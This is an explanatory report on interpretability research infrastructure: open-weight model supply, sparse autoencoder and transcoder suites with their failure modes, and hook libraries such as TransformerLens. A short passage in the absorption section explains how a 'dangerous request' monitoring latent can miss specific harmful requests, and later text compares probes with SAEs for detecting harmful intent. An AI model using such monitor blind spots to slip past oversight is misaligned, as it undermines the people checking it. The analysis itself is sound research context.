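Interpretability researchers took up GPT-2 first, then Pythia, then Llama and Gemma, and most recently Qwen, roughly in that order. They adopted Pythia in 2023 because it came with training checkpoints. Llama 2 followed the same year and was much more capable. Gemma, Google's open-weight family, became a standard subject largely because Google also published sparse autoencoders for it. Barez and colleagues report that most evidence on how well the different types of sparse autoencoder work comes from Llama and Gemma models, and that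 nobody has established whether it holds for other families. They summarize the evidence for eight types of dictionary but name a model family for only two, Gemma in both cases. This is consistent with their general statement but too little to work out each family's share.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeats an earlier paper on how language models choose between a fact they have learned and a contradicting statement in the prompt. The original used GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B. The new team ran both again with TransformerLens and added Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the results carried over. They could do this because all three models were still available, and they needed the two older ones to check the original result. The original code was harder to reuse than the models, because it was scattered over several branches and many scripts needed major changes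 before they would run.

Researchers also begin new projects on old models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (September 2025) relies on Pythia, which was then more than two years old. Good reasons for this include low cost, public checkpoints and earlier findings to compare with.

There is less evidence that interpretability work has shifted to Qwen. *Modelpedia* finds that Llama, GPT and Mistral were the most studied families at ICLR 2025, but papers for that conference were due in autumn 2024, before Qwen became the most popular open family overall. Counts of published research lag downloads by a year or more, and CSET's counts end in 2024, so any shift towards Qwen in 2025 and 2026 would barely show in either source.

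### Who supplies the models

Download counts give a more current picture of supply, but they include everyone, not just researchers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models. Cumulative downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025, and by March 2026 the gap was more than 400 million. The totals start in November 2023 and American models led at first, so Chinese models must have been ahead in monthly downloads for some time before the totals crossed.

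An earlier analysis of the same project's data, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026), attributes most of this to one company. In December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models had more downloads than those of all the other developers in the analysis combined. Five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had more downloads than the models of OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three Chinese companies combined. Models of these sizes are small enough for a university group to run. Qwen is weaker among very large models, where DeepSeek leads.

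Download counts are noisy, as Interconnects admits, because Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files. Automated software makes many of these requests. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an anonymous paper under review, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses. The paper uses better data, which count each user at most once per model per day, and includes only downloads of models less than a year old. On this measure, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8% for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Over the whole period since 2020, the figures were 6.3% and 27.5%.

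So a cleaner count also puts China ahead by the summer of 2025, but only just. It isn't a like-for-like comparison, since it includes image and speech models and credits a third of recent downloads to individuals without an affiliation, many of whom repackage other people's models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for markets:

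$$\mathrm{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of supplier $i$. Five suppliers with 20% each give an index of 0.2. If one has 80% and the other four have 5% each, the index is 0.65. By this measure downloads became less concentrated after 2021, then started to concentrate again in 2025. The index covers everything on Hugging Face, from image generators to chatbots. How concentrated interpretability's own sources are is a separate matter, on which there is only the indirect evidence that a few families dominate the published findings.

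Researchers who use open weights depend on companies continuing to release them, as Meta's case shows. Llama made Meta the most important Western source of open weights, and at the end of 2025 Llama models were still by far the most downloaded Western ones, although Meta had stopped updating them. In the spring of 2026 Meta introduced a successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a September 2026 article by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that in early August Meta announced Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Spark (trained on its outputs). Glimmer has a permissive licence, and Meta described the weights as "coming soon". Meta had not released them when the article was published, but had already announced a newer version with the same promise.

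Researchers who have the Llama 3.1 files can keep using them, and the experience with GPT-2 suggests that people will do so for years. When a supplier stops releasing open models, outsiders lose access to its next model. OpenAI's turn to closed models after GPT-2 left interpretability researchers with a 2019 model until others released open ones, and OpenAI itself returned with the open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Researchers who depend on a programming interface face a different risk, because the provider can change the terms halfway through a project. While Miller and colleagues were writing their study, OpenAI halved the amount of data that users could upload for fine-tuning, from 1 GB to 512 MB.

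Meta's output is uncertain, but Google, Nvidia, IBM, OpenAI and Microsoft have all released open weights, as have Mistral in France and several Chinese companies. RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form. But the replacements differ from Llama in ways that matter to a small laboratory. With rare exceptions, the largest and strongest open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. Chinese models often have 70 billion parameters or more, while American ones tend to be smaller and easier to run locally. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 15 H100 chips per trillion parameters, it would need 42 chips, which cost about $1.05 million. Few university groups could afford that. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 is more useful to them because it includes a 27-billion-parameter version, published under the standard Apache open-source licence. The 2.4-trillion-parameter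 version has a licence that restricts commercial use.

Restrictive licences probably affect interpretability less than they affect business, because a university that probes a model for a paper isn't selling it. The terms could matter more to a start-up that sells interpretability services, or to anyone who wants to publish a modified copy of the weights for others to check. Terms also change between versions. Moonshot's K2 had a looser licence than K3, and Alibaba opened the smaller Qwen 3.8 after first keeping the model closed. Most open-source licences rely on copyright, and the law hasn't settled whether copyright applies to weights.

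According to RedMonk, Chinese developers usually publish weights within 10 to 14 days of announcing a model, while American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. Meta released the weights of earlier Llama models on the day it announced them, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1 and never released those of Behemoth, a very large Llama model. As a result, outside researchers often can't study a new American model soon after launch.

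Relying on Chinese models has political risks as well. In late July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, along with sanctions. Within days, 235 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. The proposal was aimed at companies, not universities, but a ban that extended to the websites that host models would make new releases harder for both to get.

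Future access to open weights is uncertain because nearly all of these suppliers release them for reasons unrelated to research. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Alibaba and Google want customers for their cloud services. China subsidises its developers as part of a national plan to lead in AI. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, argued for keeping models closed: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Interpretability researchers benefit from these releases but have little influence when a company decides to stop them.

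Researchers have the fewest options when they need training data and checkpoints as well as weights. The two main families that offer all of these, Pythia and OLMo, come from non-profits, so research is at least one reason for their release. Commercial developers have been moving toward less disclosure. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These shares measure downloads, so they don't show that there are fewer fully open models than before. But most of the open models people now download have a training history that outsiders can't study.

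## Released dictionaries of model features

To use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher needs a trained dictionary as well as open weights. A student can train a dictionary for one layer of a small model, but a dictionary suite, which covers many layers of a whole model family, costs far more to train. Most researchers therefore download a released suite, so they depend on others for the dictionaries as well as the weights.

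### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns activations into latents, and a decoder, which turns latents back into activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's largest suite, write them as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ activations at one place in the model for one token, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ rows, one per latent. Multiplying it by $x$ and adding the constants in $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives each latent a score. The function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero, which leaves $f$, a list of $M$ numbers that are nearly all zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. The reconstruction is the sum of these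 directions, each multiplied by its latent's value in $f$, plus a constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. $M$ is much larger than $n$, so the dictionary has far more directions than $x$ has activations.

Suites differ mainly in their choice of activation function $\sigma$. JumpReLU, which Google uses, gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$ and keeps a score only if it exceeds $\theta$. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero.

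Training adjusts the matrices, biases and thresholds to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of nonzero latents, called L0, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. A higher $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. For most of its final suite, Google used a variant that penalises the distance from a target L0, so that it could choose the sparsity in advance.

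A toy SAE with two activations and three latents shows the trade-off. The latents' directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the encoder uses the same directions. The biases are zero, every threshold is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The activation is $x = (3.1, 3.9)$.

1. The encoder's scores are 3.1, 3.9 and $0.6 \times 3.1 + 0.8 \times 3.9 = 4.98$.
2. Only the third score exceeds 4, so $f = (0, 0, 4.98)$ and L0 is 1.
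3. The decoder gives $\hat{x} = 4.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.988, 3.984)$.
4. The squared error is $0.112^2 + 0.084^2 = 0.0196$, and the loss is $0.0196 + 0.5 = 0.52$.

An SAE with other thresholds could have used the first two latents instead. It would reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but its loss would be 1.0 because two latents would be active. Training would therefore favour the single latent, even though both descriptions of $x$ are accurate. The calculation does not establish which description matches how the model uses the activation.

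### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place but not the computation that produced them. A transcoder uses the same two equations with a different target. Its input $x$ is the residual stream just before an MLP, and its output $\hat{y}$ should match $y$, what the MLP adds to the stream. The error term becomes $\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$. If the MLP in the toy example turned $(3.1, 3.9)$ into $(0, 5)$, a transcoder could keep the same encoder, give the third latent the decoder direction $(0, 1)$, and output $(0, 4.98)$. The latent would then link an input pattern to its effect. A skip transcoder adds a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output to capture the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents only need to account for the rest.

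A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a latent in one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Anthropic used this design to trace circuits in its Claude models. In the notation above, the reconstruction for layer $\ell'$ is

$$\hat{y}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{\ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} f_\ell,$$

where $f_\ell$ holds the latents that the encoder of layer $\ell$ computes from the residual stream there, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}$ holds the directions that those latents add at layer $\ell'$. The loss sums the squared errors over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty. Because a latent can act on distant layers directly, later layers don't need latents that merely repeat it. This makes for simpler attribution graphs, which are diagrams, computed for one prompt, of which latents influenced which others and the output.

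CLTs take a lot of compute because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A 10-layer model needs 10 encoders and $10 \times 11 / 2 = 55$ decoders, and a 62-layer model needs 62 encoders and 1,953 decoders. CLTs are also imperfect substitutes for the MLPs. Barez and colleagues report that when Anthropic replaced every MLP of an 18-layer model with its CLT reconstruction, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts. Attribution graphs compensate by adding the reconstruction error back in for the prompt under study and keeping the attention patterns fixed. The graph explains what the MLPs did on that prompt but not what produced the attention patterns.

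### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 on 19 December 2025. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 in all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has SAEs at three sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Each site has dictionaries of 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and Google trained one version of each size with a target L0 of about 10 and another with a target of about 100. Every layer also has transcoders in the same sizes, with and without the skip term.

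Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so the base model alone has $62 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 = 744$ SAEs and $62 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 496$ transcoders. Google added more sizes at four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model), including residual-stream SAEs with about a million latents. It also trained crosscoders, which reconstruct the residual stream at all four depths from one set of latents. The 270-million and 1-billion models also have cross-layer transcoders.

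For the chat models, Google further trained the base-model SAEs on Gemma's replies to prompts from two public collections. McDougall and colleagues argue that most latents survive this step, so researchers can compare a latent before and after chat training.

Users have to choose among these dictionaries, but McDougall and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on what makes an SAE good. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* suggests residual-stream SAEs with 262,144 latents, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, for finding features linked to a behaviour. For attribution graphs, it suggests the transcoders, possibly the smallest ones because large graphs take so much compute.

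### Why outsiders seldom build suites

A single SAE can be a big network in its own right. The residual stream of Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers per token, so the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 262,144 latents together hold

$$2 \times 262{,}144 \times 5{,}376 = 2{,}818{,}572{,}288$$

parameters. The biases and thresholds add about half a million, for a total of 2.82 billion, or roughly a tenth of the parameters in the model it describes. At four bytes each they take up 11.3 GB, which one data-centre chip holds easily. A well-funded university group could train this SAE.

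Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), puts the whole suite at over 1 trillion trained parameters. Simple arithmetic suggests that figure is conservative. Residual-stream sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 262,000 features each, trained on all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B at two sparsity levels, have about 350 billion parameters, or 13 times as many as the model itself. That covers one site and one dictionary size in one of the suite's ten models.

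Google also had to store about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill 5,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Much of this storage is needed for activations, which SAEs use as training examples. At two bytes per number, the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B takes 10,752 bytes per token at each layer. A billion tokens across 62 layers would fill about 0.67 petabytes, before counting the other sites and models. A smaller group can avoid storing activations by recomputing them during training, but it then has to rerun the model for each new batch of SAEs.

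*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) identified the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the main limit on SAE research outside industry, and offered the first Gemma Scope suite as a remedy. Training that suite took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about a fifth of the storage used for Gemma Scope 2.

Some outsiders have still built suites by covering fewer models. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), mostly at Fudan University, trained the 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so that other groups would not have to repeat the work. An unaffiliated release from 2026, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, has one SAE for each of the 64 layers of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, trained on computer code. Each SAE has 40,960 latents, and together they have about 27 billion parameters, under 3% of Google's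 trillion. The developer built the suite to help train a smaller model that speeds up the large one, not for general interpretability research. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a 2026 conference paper on steering refusals, covers every layer of two small Qwen3.5 models.

Alibaba released a suite of SAEs for its own Qwen models in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, or 544 SAEs counting every layer. They cover only the residual stream. One group of 48 SAEs, whose exact shapes Qwen gives, has 25.8 billion parameters in total, while the model it describes has about 30 billion.

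| Suite | Maker | Released | Models | Sites | Latents per dictionary | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU SAEs |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, base only | Every layer and sublayer | 32K and 128K | TopK SAEs, modified |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | December 2025 | All ten Gemma 3 models | Attention, MLP, residual stream | 16K to 1M | JumpReLU SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders, CLTs |
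| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK SAEs |
| REINS-SAE | Researchers on refusal | 2026 | Qwen3.5 2B and 4B | Residual stream | 20K for the 4B model | SAEs |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | Unaffiliated developer | 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B | Every layer | 41K | TopK SAEs, for code |

Only Google's second suite has transcoders, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders alongside sparse autoencoders. Researchers who want to trace circuits in other model families need separate releases, such as the transcoders that Michael Hanna and colleagues published for Qwen3 in 2025.

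### What researchers have found with them

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, secrets that models keep, and safer training. In the hallucination study, Javier Ferrando and colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, found some latents in Gemma 2 that were active when the model recognised a name and others that were active when it did not. Steering with these latents could make the model decline questions about people it knew or invent answers about people it didn't know. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the Qwen3 transcoders, which have 163,840 latents each. In the larger models, it found latents that represented a word the model was about to write, such as "accountant", and caused the model to write "an" instead of "a" before it.

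Such studies show that the latents can affect behaviour in the expected way, but not that simpler methods would have done worse. SAEs have mostly done worse than simpler methods when the two were compared. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford published AxBench, a benchmark that uses Gemma 2 2B and 9B with SAEs from Gemma Scope. One task is steering, where a method has to get a given concept into the model's answer while the answer stays fluent and still follows the instruction. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The other task is detecting whether a passage contains the concept. The strongest methods there included subtracting the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it. SAEs were not competitive on either task.

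*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) cites a similar result for classification, in which SAEs did no better than standard logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no tasks.

#### Absorption

A latent can also fail to fire on examples of its own concept. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that seems to represent words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. This happens because of the sparsity term in the loss. An SAE with separate latents for the letter and the word would have to activate both on "short", for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the decoder direction for "short" also includes the direction for an initial S, one latent is enough and the penalty falls to $\lambda$.

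David Chanin and colleagues identified this problem and named it feature absorption. They trained a probe for the same concept as the latent and looked for inputs where the probe responded and the latent didn't. A researcher who had only the latent's label would have no reason to suspect a gap. This is serious for monitoring, because a latent labelled "dangerous request" might miss exactly those requests that have a more specific latent of their own. Google used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, partly to reduce absorption. This technique trains a series of nested dictionaries, so the smaller ones have to reconstruct the activations without the specialised latents of the larger ones.

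#### Different dictionaries from different seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. With 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. The effect appeared in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. It was stronger for TopK, the kind in Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, than for an older design that penalises the size of the activations. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The toy example above shows how different seeds can lead to different features, since one latent or two could describe the same activation almost equally well.

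Later work suggests that the latents that change from seed to seed matter less than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. The stable latents contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As groups, though, they often covered the same small set of directions in every run, but each SAE divided those directions up differently. So a finding based on a stable latent is fairly safe, while one based on a single unstable latent may be partly a product of the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that SAEs can perform alike without having the same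 features.

Users of a released suite can rarely check whether a latent would reappear in another training run, because that requires a second SAE trained with the same settings but a different random seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one combination of size and sparsity at each of the four chosen depths. In other cases, researchers have to train the second SAE themselves.

#### Labels that fit untrained models

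The latents in a suite come without labels. The usual way to label them at scale is to show a language model passages where a latent is active and ask for a description. McDougall and colleagues describe a way to score these descriptions. The language model receives a description and a shuffled list of passages, and has to identify the ones that activate the latent. A high score means the description predicts the latent's behaviour well.

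*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that the procedure gave similarly good scores to SAEs trained on Pythia models and SAEs trained on models of the same design with random weights. A likely reason is that a random network still gives the same word similar activations each time it occurs, so its SAE can find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe.

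This result shows that a high score can't establish that a latent reflects something the model learned, but it doesn't show that the latents of trained models are meaningless. Establishing that a latent reflects something learned takes an intervention, such as steering, or a comparison with a random model as a control. The control is easy to run with Pythia and other open-weight models, because anyone can randomise the weights and train a second SAE, but a downloaded suite doesn't include it.

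#### Latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski, of Anthropic and Georgia Tech, tested how much transcoders add beyond individual MLP neurons, which dictionaries were meant to improve on. They compared the two using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, including some from Gemma Scope 2. They call a latent a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of one neuron.

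Neuron features were rare in early layers. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% for the 27-billion-parameter model. They fire far more often than other latents, so their share of all latent activations was even higher, at 57.9% and 82.8%. They were also more stable across seeds. In one pair of transcoders with about 262,000 latents each, 14,200 latents were neuron features, and 12,600 of those (about 89%) had a strong match under a different seed, compared with about 3% of the other 248,000 or so.

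Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced MLPs with a pruned version that kept only the most active neurons and corrected the output with one trained matrix. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. So part of what transcoders learn seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting what the model does. This is encouraging for outside researchers, because neurons come with the weights and don't need a separate release.

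### Why Google lowered the priority of SAE research

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduced the largest suite of SAEs, says that Google's interpretability team had already "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs". The team explained why in March 2025. When it tried to use SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simple linear probes did better, especially on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training examples. SAEs trained on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it. The team decided to judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks, and to keep SAEs as one tool among several. The suite's technical paper lists problems the team hopes others will use it to work on, such as debugging strange behaviour and finding out how jailbreaks work, and says that the team is "less excited" about new SAE designs.

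In both Google's test and AxBench, the researchers knew which concept they were looking for. Barez and colleagues, who are critical of SAEs in other respects, say that SAEs were designed for cases where researchers don't know which features exist. For a known concept, they too recommend probes and other supervised methods. A probe for harmful intent needs examples of harmful intent, whereas an SAE can find a pattern that nobody thought to collect examples of. This defence is reasonable but hard to test, because a fair comparison needs a model with an unknown property that somebody can later confirm.

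In a 2025 paper on choosing features for steering, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov defended SAEs using the AxBench benchmark. They noted that some latents respond to a concept in the input while others affect the output, and that latents chosen for their response to the input often steer badly. When they kept only the latents with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and came close to supervised methods.

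Alibaba's team makes a more practical case in *Qwen-Scope*, which describes a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking latents by how active they were on the bad answer turned up one for Chinese text, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. The team then used similar latents during training to make such mixing rarer. This is a good illustration of how developers could use a suite, but it is weaker as evidence, since a probe for Chinese would be easy to train and the team reporting the success also made the dictionaries.

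The evidence supports Google's decision better than it supports abandoning SAEs. When a researcher can name a concept and gather examples of it, simple methods usually work better than SAEs and don't require a suite of them. SAEs are still a sensible way to generate hypotheses, which the researcher then has to test by other means.

### What a suite commits its users to

Each dictionary fits one layer of one model. Gemma Scope 2, which was built for Gemma 3, can't be used directly to study Llama or Gemma 4, which Google has since released. Some reuse is possible within a family, and the Qwen team tells users that dictionaries trained on a base model are reasonable for exploring its chat version. But a new generation of models needs new dictionaries. Google published Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 in December, so people who relied on the suite waited nine months.

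Users also inherit the maker's choices about method, including the kind of SAE, the range of sizes and sparsity levels, the seed (usually just one), and the text that supplied the activations. A concept that rarely occurs in that text is unlikely to get its own latent. Google trained its Gemma 3 SAEs on text from the same distribution as the model's training data, and Alibaba used in-house data. Neither company has published the text. Outsiders can use and test these dictionaries, but they can't retrain them on the same text to see whether a surprising latent reappears.

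The terms also depend on the supplier. Google released Gemma Scope 2 under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, modify and share it with attribution. Qwen's conditions for its 48 SAEs forbid using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", and ban content that violates "socialist core values". Anyone who breaks the conditions loses permission automatically, and Qwen keeps the right to interpret them. An academic who steers a model to study refusals is probably within the rules, but a company that sells audits would be at greater risk of breaking them.

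A downloaded suite keeps working if its maker loses interest, just as downloaded weights do. Future releases are less certain, since Google's team has said its research interests have moved elsewhere and Alibaba built its suite partly to improve its own models. Researchers who don't want to wait can use neurons instead, which are available as soon as a developer publishes the weights. Neurons work best as a substitute in late layers and for common concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that responded to each of 1,500 specific two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLPs among specialised sub-networks, the best-matching neuron fired on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases. For concepts this narrow, researchers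 still need a dictionary, and they have to train one themselves if nobody has released it.

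## Shared libraries and interactive platforms

To run an experiment with open weights and a released dictionary, a researcher also needs software that can capture the model's activations as it runs, because the standard code for running a model discards them after using them. Many outside researchers don't write this software themselves. They use free libraries such as TransformerLens, nnsight and SAELens, or the website Neuronpedia, and so depend on the small groups that maintain these tools.

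### What a hook-based library does

Most people run open-weight models with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which uses PyTorch, a general framework for neural networks. According to the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, a model's weights are fairly easy to extract from such code, but its activations are much harder to extract.

PyTorch lets users attach a function, called a hook, that runs whenever the model reaches a certain component. TransformerLens places named hook points throughout the model. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a hook point passes on its input unchanged until a researcher attaches a function to it. The function can then save, edit or replace the activation.

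The John and Mary experiment takes about a dozen lines:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")

clean = "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
corrupted = "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"
place = "blocks.5.hook_out"

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)

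def patch(resid, hook):
    resid[:, -5, :] = cache[place][:, -5, :]
    return resid

logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])

mary = model.to_tokens(" Mary", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]
john = model.to_tokens(" John", prepend_bos=False)[0, 0]
print(logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john])
```

1. *Load a model.* `boot_transformers` downloads GPT-2 small and adds the hook points. The model is small enough for an ordinary processor, hence `device="cpu"`.
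2. *Name a place.* `blocks.5.hook_out` is the residual stream as it leaves block 5. Blocks count from zero, so this is the sixth layer.
3. *Cache the activations.* `run_with_cache` processes the clean prompt and files every activation under the name of its hook point. Each residual-stream entry has three dimensions: the prompt, the token position, and the 768 numbers at that position.
4. *Change one.* `patch` overwrites the activations at the fifth token from the end, which is the second name, with the values from the clean run.
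5. *Rerun.* `run_with_hooks` processes the corrupted prompt and calls `patch` when the model reaches the chosen place.
6. *Compare.* The last three lines look up the two names in the vocabulary and print the logit difference between them. A positive number means that the patch brought "Mary" back.

To cover all 12 layers and 15 positions, a researcher puts the patch in a loop, and TransformerLens includes ready-made code for such sweeps.

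The code is short enough that mistakes are easy to miss. If `patch` returned the whole saved activation, it would overwrite the residual stream at every position. Later layers work only from the residual stream, so the model would give the clean answer whichever layer the researcher patched, and every patch would seem to succeed. Leftover hooks can also cause errors. `run_with_hooks` removes its functions when the run ends, but a function that a researcher attaches by hand alters every later run until somebody removes it.

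### TransformerLens 3.0 and the weights it no longer changes

`TransformerBridge` dates from TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026. Earlier versions rewrote every architecture into one common form, so that an analysis written for GPT-2 would also run on Llama. In the release announcement, *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls this approach beautiful in theory but the project's biggest source of trouble. Each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and any difference between the rewritten model and the original could introduce a bug. Support lagged behind the models people wanted to study.

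The new design keeps Hugging Face's code and wraps it. For each architecture, an adapter identifies which parts are the attention, the MLP and so on, and puts standard hook points around them. Version 2.0 supported about two dozen model families. By the project's own count, 3.0 supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models. The project has not tested all of these models, and its compatibility list shows which ones it has verified from end to end. Larson describes support for Mamba, which is not a transformer, as a rough proof of concept. At release, the new loader lacked the old one's option for spreading a model over several GPUs.

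The change that matters most for research is less visible. The old loader altered a model's weights by default, in ways that leave its predictions alone but change its activations. One step, `center_writing_weights`, makes every component's contribution to the residual stream average to zero. This is harmless in GPT-2 because the model subtracts the average from the residual stream before any component reads it. Suppose a component writes the three numbers $(4, 1, 1)$. Their mean is 2, so the processed version writes $(2, -1, -1)$. Later components receive the same thing in both cases. A researcher who saves the activation does not, because the list's length falls from

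$$\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 4.2 \quad\text{to}\quad \sqrt{2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.4.$$

A second step, `center_unembed`, shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. This leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between logits. A third step, `fold_ln`, merges the learned parameters of the model's rescaling steps into the weights that follow.

The processing doesn't change the result of the patching experiment, because the experiment swaps activations that were processed the same way and reports a difference. Other findings don't transfer as easily between original and processed activations. In the toy example, a steering vector of length 5 is about 1.2 times as long as the original activation and twice as long as the processed one, so two papers that report the same steering strength may have steered by quite different amounts relative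 to the activations. An SAE trained on processed activations will run on original ones without an error but return misleading latents. If a paper gives only the model and the layer, readers have to guess which version it used.

TransformerLens 3.0 keeps a model's original weights unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which restores the old processing. Keeping the original weights should make new work easier to compare with work done in other libraries. But if someone updates an old notebook by changing only the loading line, its activations will differ from those in the paper it came from. The old loader is due to be removed in the next major version, after which the simplest way to rerun such a notebook may be to install an old version of the library.

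### nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The nnsight library worked directly on the original Hugging Face models from the start. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) compares this approach with rewriting the models. Rewriting gives all models the same layout but can introduce small numerical differences. Direct access preserves a model's exact behaviour, but researchers have to handle naming differences between models. For example, GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and Llama under `model.layers`.

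Direct access also exposes researchers to changes in Hugging Face's code. From version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly instead of as the first item in a tuple. Code written for the old format selected item 0, which after the update would be the activations for the first prompt in the batch, so an experiment on eight prompts could use only one without raising an error. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. His library, nnterp, is built on nnsight and uses the same names for the parts of more than 50 model variants. Whenever it loads a model, it runs a few tests, such as whether interventions affect the output. These tests caught the problem on the first day, although Dumas describes them as sanity checks and not guarantees.

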